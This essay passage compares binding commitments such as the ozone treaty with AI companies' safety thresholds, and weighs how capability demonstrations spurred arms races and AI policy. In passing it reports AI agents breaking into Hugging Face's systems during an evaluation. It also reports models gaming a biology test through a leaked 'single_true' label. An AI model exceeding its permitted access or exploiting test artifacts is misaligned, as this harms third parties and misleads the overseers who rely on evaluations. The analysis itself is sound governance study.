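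Adjustment works only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment in London in 1990. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they adopted the adjustments on 29 June, and these took effect on 7 March 1991. The amendment took effect in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it by then.

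The parties have tightened many limits by adjustment. These are the changes for richer countries at four of their meetings:

| Meeting | Chemical | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Main CFCs | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Main CFCs | None from 2000 | None from 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | 3.1% of 1989 CFC use, plus 1989 HCFC use | 2.8% of 1989 CFC use, plus 1989 HCFC use |
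| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide, a pesticide | None from 2010 | None from 2005 |

The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, in Vienna, lowered the cap on HCFCs by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight". For a country that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 4,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, the cap fell from 7,100 tonnes to 6,800. The change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

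The treaty requires the reviews but leaves the cuts to the parties, so a worrying assessment doesn't lead to tighter limits until delegates have negotiated them. The original *Montreal Protocol*, signed in 1987, did include cuts that needed no further decision. A cut of 20% from 1986 levels would take effect in mid-1993, and a reduction to half of 1986 levels would follow in mid-1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Governments that wanted better evidence before halving their use would have had to win that vote. None tried, because the parties first agreed in London to replace the halving with a phase-out.

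### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI companies have written commitments that look more automatic, because they name both the result and the response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help.
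- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it.

The rule was first tested in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-6 Astra was not involved. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

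Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, classed Astra as Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

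It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its rule. Read strictly, the rule required the company to stop all development of Astra until it had settled on a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI worked out the new requirements over several weeks while continuing the Astra work that met them. Under a looser reading, OpenAI only had to specify safeguards, and it had done so for all the work it allowed. Astra also officially became Critical on the day OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient, so the halt clause never clearly applied. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to update its rules before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the update as future work.

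OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and it reported that the safeguards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It is unclear how much of this was due to the threshold, because OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The break-in would probably have led to a pause even without a framework.

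### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

The cyber threshold depends on how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. It also scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Someone who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems are not many. OpenAI didn't argue this, so a vague threshold doesn't always favour the company that applies it.

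Exact numbers don't remove the need for judgement either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions with a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions, and its score was 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI uses the higher figure, as a cautious company should, and that choice put Astra above the warning level. For three other biology tests, OpenAI admits that setting a level "is difficult". It based those levels on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored below all three.

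Outsiders have even less evidence for judging whether a model meets the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model counts as High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI concluded that Astra fell short, but nobody outside could check that, because it depends on how much faster the company's own staff now work.

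The people who would lose most from a halt also decide whether one is due. OpenAI's management appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, with or without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Since November, outsiders have been able to see more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's models, code and researchers, and OpenAI expects reports from the work. That should make it harder to ignore an awkward result. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still says that the company's own group and board committee review and oversee its decisions.

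### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of ability and the safety measures each would need. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew its safety procedures.

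Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment, and Anthropic would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied, whereas Anthropic could drop its commitment itself.

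The company gave two main reasons. Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected, which fits OpenAI's experience. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The second reason is serious, since pausing alone might achieve little beyond letting a competitor take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports Anthropic's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. The pledge seems to have been partly a bet that other companies would make the same one, and they didn't on the scale Anthropic needed.

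The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and some outside review. These make it easier to see what the company is doing but don't require it to stop. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May, according to its page listing them.

A company will keep its rule if following it does the company less harm than changing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause does a company 10 units of harm if its rivals also pause and 50 if they don't, and that rewriting the rule does 20 through criticism and lost trust. The company will pause alongside its rivals but rewrite the rule if it would have to pause alone. Parties to the Montreal Protocol have more reason to keep their limits, because their competitors face the same limits and no country can loosen its own by itself.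 Leaving the treaty is possible but expensive, because Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it.

OpenAI proposed something similar for AI on 30 November. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants leading developers to share thresholds and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. It is easy to calculate, but OpenAI concedes that an intelligence score doesn't show whether people can control the model. The plan also needs rivals to agree, which Anthropic's pledge failed to bring about.

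### The case for revisable rules

People should still be able to change such rules. If the CFC limits agreed in 1987 had been permanent, rich countries could still be using half as much as they did in 1986. People who write a threshold for an ability that no system yet has will also get some of the details wrong. One of OpenAI's biology tests asked a model to pick out which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without telling it how many did. OpenAI found that some versions of its models had worked out the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". It retired the test, and a rule requiring the company to use it forever would have been worse than no rule.

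The procedure for revising such rules matters more than whether they can be revised. Parties to the ozone treaty have to wait six months after a proposal, consider a published assessment and persuade other governments, some of which want the opposite. They need the same kind of collective decision to exempt a use they consider critical. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and its management approves any changes.

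OpenAI's own rules let it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if OpenAI rigorously confirms this, announces the change publicly, keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. These conditions are better than a general right to reconsider, although OpenAI again decides whether they hold. Companies could also promise to publish any weakening of their rules months before it takes effect, and not to weaken a threshold that a model in training is approaching. These promises wouldn't stop a determined company, but they would give critics time to object.

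### What a human-blind AI could set off

Advance commitments suit a human-blind AI in one respect, because the AI would not have to explain the triggering result to anybody. For example, two governments might agree to install monitors in each other's data centres once a monitor catches 99% of hidden training runs in a blind test. The AI could design the monitor without knowing that the agreement exists, and inspectors would only have to check whether the monitor met the threshold.

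People would first have to choose the 99% figure, agree on who runs the test and persuade both governments to sign. Choosing that figure would probably take up most of the negotiation, because each side would be guessing how soon anyone could reach it.

The rule's writers would also have had to foresee the result. Nobody could have written a rule about an ozone hole in 1980, because nobody expected one, and a system that is good at science will presumably produce many unexpected findings. The ozone treaty's reviews can deal with surprises because the panels may consider any evidence that has turned up since the last review. But the people on those panels have to interpret the evidence and recommend a response, and people would still have to do the same with an unexpected result from a human-blind AI.

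People would also have to defend the rule afterwards. As the monitor's score approached 99%, a government that regretted the agreement might ask for a stricter test or argue that "hidden" needed a new definition. Some of these requests would be reasonable, as OpenAI's retirement of the leaky biology test was. A human-blind AI couldn't tell them apart from excuses, because it would have no idea what the government was trying to avoid.

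## When a demonstration makes matters worse

If governments haven't agreed in advance how to respond to a result, they may respond in a way that the people who produced it would hate. Whether that response is counterproductive depends on whether it is judged by what those people wanted or by the policy's stated aim, in light of what was learned later. A government's policy can ruin a rival's hopes while serving the government's own aims, and it can fail to achieve those aims even if it was a sensible choice on the evidence available at the time.

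### The test that Moscow kept quiet

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1949 and didn't announce the test. According to Burr (2009), Soviet leaders wanted secrecy so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own nuclear work, and they didn't know that the Americans could detect a test.

On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped dust from the air, and technicians found radioactive traces on them. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. American and British planes then collected more samples. A contractor called Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the dust separately, while Navy scientists tested rainwater they had collected in Alaska and Washington since April. The evidence indicated that a plutonium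 bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. A panel that included Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer backed the finding on 20 September, and President Truman announced it three days later. History News Network reports that the White House wanted to speak before the Kremlin could boast. The Kremlin had no plan to do so, and the Americans publicised the test themselves.

The CIA had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated that estimate three days before Truman announced the Soviet test. The physicist Herbert York, who later ran one of the American weapons laboratories, thought the surprise was largely unnecessary. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he recalls that in 1945 most American atomic scientists had expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years. It took four years and six weeks. Most officials had forgotten the forecast or never heard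 it, and they thought the Soviet Union was technologically backward.

### The advisers' case against the hydrogen bomb

The physicist Edward Teller had wanted for years to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what a plane or ship can carry. Teller, Senator Brien McMahon and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the Super as the answer to the Soviet test. On 5 October Strauss urged the commission to make an all-out effort to build it, according to Time's *The Atom*.

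The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, for several reasons:

- The bomb would devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale.
- Nothing short of a full test would show whether a design worked, though the committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even.
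- It might cost more than atomic bombs for the same area of damage.
- Building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same, and if the Soviets used one, American atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively.

The advisers recommended making more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield. But six of them wrote that mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration of the feasibility" of the Super until world opinion changed, and wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could develop the bomb without testing it and existing instruments would probably detect the test. The air filters had just shown that such detection was realistic.

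### Why Truman went ahead

Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, told Truman that the five commissioners were divided. Lilienthal, the chairman, opposed the bomb, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Smyth pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb only if that failed. Dean thought renouncing it publicly would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

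Others did not want to approach Moscow first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the Soviets to build the hydrogen bomb regardless and wanted to get there first, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told Truman that earlier atomic negotiations had been futile, according to Time. The plan that Bernard Baruch took to the United Nations in 1946 had already failed.

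Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the advocates won by arguing that the Soviets, having tested an atomic bomb so early, might well be ahead on the hydrogen bomb too. This was a guess, since the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the Soviets tested their first hydrogen bomb in August 1953. News that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets early American work on the Super came too late to affect the decision, although the bomb's advocates used it afterwards.

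Truman complained of being "blitzed into the thing" by the military, but he probably never seriously considered refusing, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. Lilienthal, Acheson and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, met him on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press, and Truman asked, "What the hell are we waiting for?"

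In his letter to Lilienthal that day, summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Truman told the commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department. In public, Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said only that the commission would "continue" its work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not order a crash programme until March, when he made the bomb a matter of the highest urgency and approved preparations to produce it.

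### Whether he was right

The Soviet leaders' secrecy had failed. *NSC 68* records that Truman also ordered a review of American strategy on the day of his announcement. In April the reviewers called for much higher military spending, which Burr says the Soviets had hoped to avoid. But the test also helped the Soviets in one way, by making Stalin confident enough to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

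The best defence of Truman comes from Soviet archives. German Goncharov, a physicist at the Soviet weapons laboratory, reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, almost twenty months before Truman's announcement. By that autumn, Andrei Sakharov had thought of the design for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the Soviet Union would have built the bomb anyway, and Truman would have been blamed for letting the Soviets get ahead.

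However, the Soviet programme was a reaction to the Americans. Soviet leaders ordered the 1948 work because Fuchs's documents convinced them that the United States was making rapid progress. Truman's announcement then made them hurry. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, says that a top-level committee discussed the Soviet hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement, and the government ordered a one-megaton version on 26 February.

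American tests had a similar effect. By early 1954 Soviet physicists had given up on one design, and the most promising replacement looked so difficult that they had lost heart. On 1 March the United States exploded a very powerful hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. The Soviet team concluded that an efficient method must exist. Since they had ruled out the others, they decided it had to be a two-stage bomb, in which an atomic explosion compresses the fusion fuel. They worked out how to do it in March and April, and tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. In 1948 Fuchs had passed on the key idea of using radiation from the atomic bomb to do the compressing, but Holloway writes that Soviet scientists didn't understand its significance at the time.

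York thought the advisers had been basically right. Without a hydrogen bomb, the United States would still have had a large atomic arsenal, and in 1952 it tested an ordinary atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons, comparable to the 400-kiloton hydrogen bomb that the Soviets tested a year later. Truman had said he wanted the country to be able to defend itself against any aggressor. By the end of 1955, either side could build bombs that would destroy a city. The Atomic Energy Commission had warned Truman that the United States might be the more vulnerable side, because a ship could carry a bomb too big for any plane.

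Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb was reasonable given what he knew, and renouncing it unilaterally probably wouldn't have stopped Stalin. The failure to approach the Soviet Union first is harder to defend. Fermi and Rabi, who opposed the bomb, and Dean and Strauss, who were prepared to build it, all wanted to do so. According to the New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised the question with the other. Stalin might well have refused, but asking would have delayed the United States by at most a few months.

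### Counting missiles nobody had seen

After Sputnik, Americans had good reason to think that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM. The "missile gap" was a claim about how many it would build, which the launch of a satellite couldn't show. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if Soviet leaders made them a priority.

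The Gaither Report, which reached Eisenhower in November 1957, warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It urged him to raise the number of planned American ICBMs from 80 to 600. The official estimates of Soviet missiles were also high at first, and they fell as the evidence improved:

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected around mid-1961 |
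|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 ready to launch |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The September figure relied on photographs from satellites, which had begun sending film back to earth in August 1960. Even that figure was too high if NASA's history is right that the Soviet Union deployed only four of its first ICBMs. By then John Kennedy had won the presidency after campaigning on the missile gap. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and in October McNamara's deputy said publicly that the United States was ahead.

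The United States went on to build 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles. The false estimates can't be the whole reason, because officials settled on these numbers after learning the estimates were wrong. The Air Force had wanted many more missiles, and Congress would have attacked deep cuts. But McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known Soviet plans more accurately.

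Khrushchev had encouraged the Americans to overestimate his missile force by boasting that his factories made missiles like sausages. The boast earned him some prestige for about three years, but the Americans took it seriously and built a force he couldn't match. In 1962 he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up the difference. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union began a build-up that passed the American total of ICBMs around 1970. The United States, which had set out to stay ahead in missiles, then faced the large Soviet force it had wrongly imagined in 1957.

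### DeepSeek and the second Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of reasoning, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million in computing, a figure that left out research and earlier experiments. Alarm spread about a week later. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the next day Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called the release a wake-up call.

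As in 1957, people used the event to argue for what they already wanted. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and supporters and opponents of those controls both cited R1 as evidence for their position.

| | Controls have failed | Controls should be tighter |
|---|---|---|
| What R1 showed | A Chinese company caught up with weaker chips | A Chinese company caught up using chips that it should never have been able to buy |
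| Role of scarcity | It forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient | It was DeepSeek's main problem, as its founder had said in 2024 |
| What would happen next | China would develop its own chips, and American companies would lose the market | China would fall behind once training needed far more chips |
| Who said so | Nvidia's chief executive, among others | Anthropic's chief executive, among others |

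Both men had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. The release couldn't settle the argument, because nobody knew how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek had been free to buy any chips it wanted. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The government banned their sale to China in October 2023. R1 was therefore strong evidence that the first version had a loophole, but only weak evidence about the rules in force by 2025.

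The policies proposed after DeepSeek released R1 had little to do with how the model worked. Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting almost all ties between American and Chinese AI, including research, but his bill did not become law that year. He and Senator Elizabeth Warren also asked the government to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia still sold to China. OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked for freedom to train on copyrighted material and for federal rules that would override state ones.

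The most direct response was to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices, as Texas, Taiwan and Australia did within weeks. In April the Trump administration required licences for the H20, but in the summer it let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, and Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American AI on 23 January. Both came before the scare, though they are often linked to it.

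DeepSeek gained worldwide fame and users, but it also faced tighter limits on chips for some months, so its release was only partly counterproductive by its own standard. The controls were meant to slow Chinese AI, but the policy both tightened and loosened within a year, which leaves little to judge it by. The Sputnik comparison survived anyway, and in July 2026 *China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026) applied it to an AI model trained in China, under a headline about how Trump could win where Biden had failed.

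### Why one side's success makes the other build

A demonstration shows that something can be done, and a rival may conclude that it had better do it first. A country in this position will build a weapon when

f × s × L > K

Here f is the chance that the weapon can be made to work, s is the chance that the rival will build it if it works, L is the harm of facing a rival who has it when you don't, and K is the cost of building it. The figures below are invented, with L at 100 and K at 30.

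| | f | s | f × s × L | Does the country build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows whether the weapon works | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | No |
| The rival turns out to be more capable than expected | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | Yes |
| Somebody proves that the weapon works | 1 | 0.4 | 40 | Yes |
| Somebody proves it, but the rival makes a pledge that can be checked | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | No |

The Soviet atomic test raised the Americans' estimate of the chance that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb. The Americans did not know that the Soviets were already working on one. The American explosion of March 1954 made a hydrogen bomb seem more feasible to Soviet physicists. In the missile gap, American analysts estimated what the Soviet Union could build, and many politicians assumed it would build that much. Fermi and Rabi's proposal would have worked by lowering the estimated chance that a rival would build the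 bomb.

Once one country starts building, its rival's estimate of s rises to nearly 1, so the rival builds too. Building costs each side 30 and gives neither an advantage, so both would have been better off if neither had started. Proof that the weapon works makes matters worse in this case. Evidence about the other side's intentions can help a lot, but physics experiments rarely provide it.

### Hubinger's worry about STEM AI

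Evan Hubinger saw a similar danger in his own proposal for an AI trained only on science, engineering and mathematics. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he points out that this STEM AI, unlike the other ten designs, couldn't help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. It is supposed to be safe because it never thinks about people, so it can't think about how to align an AI with them. Because it would advance technology but not alignment, it could create a "vulnerable world situation", in which its inventions make it much easier to build advanced AI without making that AI any more likely to be safe. In terms of the rule above, the inventions would raise f for everyone who learned of them.

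Hubinger replies that if people want advanced AI for things like cures for diseases, STEM AI might provide them, and its developers could stop there. But a competitor who wants a general system could use the same inventions to build one.

He also suggests that the developers could gain a decisive lead and use it to work on aligning later systems. The nuclear precedent suggests the lead could be short. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and the Soviets tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the Americans did. The United States used its four years mostly to make more bombs, and its one attempt at international control failed. AI developers might be more careful, especially if they planned ahead, but they would have to hide the inventions that gave them the lead or accept that others would copy them.

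His third suggestion is to point the AI at inventions that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, which is running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He calls it "quite unclear" whether this would be possible or would help. The suggestion also fits poorly with the design, because the AI would be helping to build a very good model of a human.

The developers could also refuse to pose dangerous problems, asking for medicines but not computer chips, for instance. This is probably the most practical reply, but the line is hard to draw. One of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts contained a theoretical improvement in multiplying tables of numbers, a problem in pure mathematics that also makes up most of the computing in AI. A human-blind AI couldn't help decide what to withhold, since it couldn't predict what a rival would do with a result. It might still help lower s by designing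 sensors that show whether a rival is secretly training an AI.

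## What governments did after AI systems showed new abilities

Over the past decade, governments have responded to several demonstrations of new AI abilities. After DeepSeek's release in 2025, people mostly cited the model in support of chip policies they already wanted. In other cases, it is easier to compare what officials were doing before and after the event. In all of those cases, officials heard about the new ability from a company, a briefing or the press.

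### AlphaGo in South Korea and China

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Two days after the last game, the government said it would invest 1 trillion won in AI, about $863 million according to CSET's *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*. At a hastily arranged meeting, President Park Geun-hye called AlphaGo a wake-up call and proposed a council to overhaul the country's research, according to the Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. Six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, had agreed to back an AI research centre.

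The government could not have recruited six companies and planned four years of spending in two days, and Gizmodo noted that the centre was reportedly already in the works. The match probably determined when Park made the announcement and how much attention it got. It is less clear how much of the money was spent. A year later, after Park had lost office in a corruption scandal, Korea Exposé reported that her government had invested 20.2 billion won in public-private AI projects. That is about 2% of the trillion won announced, though the figure may leave out other spending.

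It is harder to tell whether AlphaGo caused China's AI plan. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee points out in *AI Superpowers* that this was less than two months after AlphaGo beat China's own champion, Ke Jie. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's earlier win over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment" that made officials rethink their strategy immediately. Quartz and Axios's *China declares AI war with U.S.* (2017) give similar accounts, and Quartz adds that the professors were unnamed. Ding, Quartz and Axios all got the story from the *New York Times*, so their reports amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

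Chinese officials were also already planning for AI. Their "Internet Plus" programme, which they later tied closely to AI, dates from 2015. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and Zhu, 2020), written by contributors to the 2017 plan, gives the plan's dates as 2015–2030, which hints that work on it began before AlphaGo's victory. The Chinese Academy of Engineering was promoting a programme called AI 2.0, which Pan (2016) set out in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. *AI Policy and China*, by translators at Stanford's DigiChina project, offered several readings of the 2017 plan, including that it was a product of central planning, "not a moonshot", and that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre.

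The dates in Ding's report also suggest that the Chinese government didn't rethink its policy immediately. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost, it announced 15 big science projects to run until 2030, and AI wasn't one of them. It added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth in February 2017. Between those dates, the Obama White House published three reports on AI. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Ding says that Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped similarly after the match and after the White House reports. Elsa Kania, an expert on Chinese defence technology, adds that the reports got more attention in China than in the United States because Chinese readers thought a national strategy was coming.

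A few reports about American intentions may have affected Beijing as much as the AlphaGo match did. The match showed that the technology worked, and the reports suggested that the Americans meant to pursue it. The match probably helped people who already wanted an AI plan to get one sooner, and at a higher level of government.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was easier to judge than a Go match because any official could try it. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in the spring of 2022 and put the same questions to 504 in the spring of 2023.

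| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who think government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Officials who expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Officials who expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The rise in support is too big to be an accident of who answered, if both groups were random samples. The standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance, is

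√(0.56 × 0.44/524 + 0.74 × 0.26/504) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. Support rose by 18.

The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT was the cause. Hatz and colleagues say they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences", though they note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in AI regulation. OpenAI and other companies released several more systems in those months, and the press covered them constantly. Prominent researchers also signed public letters in 2023 calling for a pause or warning of disaster. There was no comparison group of officials who had read the letters but missed ChatGPT.

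The officials' new opinion was also vague. Across both surveys, 52% felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI but disagreed about what to do. Most officials supported stricter privacy rules and retraining for workers, but 58% rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

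Legislators proposed many more bills than they passed. According to the studies that Hatz and colleagues cite, bills on AI in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 that year and enacted 14. Most of those 14 dealt with particular uses, such as faked videos in political advertising.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 the Trump administration reversed part of its AI policy within weeks of learning about one model. On 20 March the White House had published a legislative framework that would leave AI companies largely free to race China. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted agencies to be able to understand what the most advanced models can do. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not release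 it to the public.

The table separates what the model did from what Anthropic said and did about it.

| | What happened | Who could check it in April |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and developed working attacks | Anthropic, a few outside testers and the companies it let in |
| What Anthropic said | The model had found thousands of flaws and was too dangerous to release generally | Nobody outside could check the danger, which was a forecast of misuse |
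| What Anthropic showed | The flaws, to companies that could help to fix them | Those companies |
| What Anthropic restricted | Access, which it gave to selected companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft | Anyone who tried to buy it |

The restriction may have persuaded officials more than anything Anthropic said, because a company that announces a breakthrough usually wants customers, and Anthropic was turning them away. The announcement was still good publicity for its technology, and some people dismissed it as hype. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, replied that the companies that had joined Anthropic's programme to fix the flaws all seemed to think the danger was real.

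Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* collects more independent evidence that arrived in May. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had Mythos attack two simulated computer networks. It broke through the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had broken through before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke through the first in 3 of 10. XBOW, a security company, found Mythos extremely good at spotting flaws in source code but weaker at confirming that an attacker could use them, and thought it tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice. Anthropic's claims mostly held up, but American officials had already been acting on them for a month.

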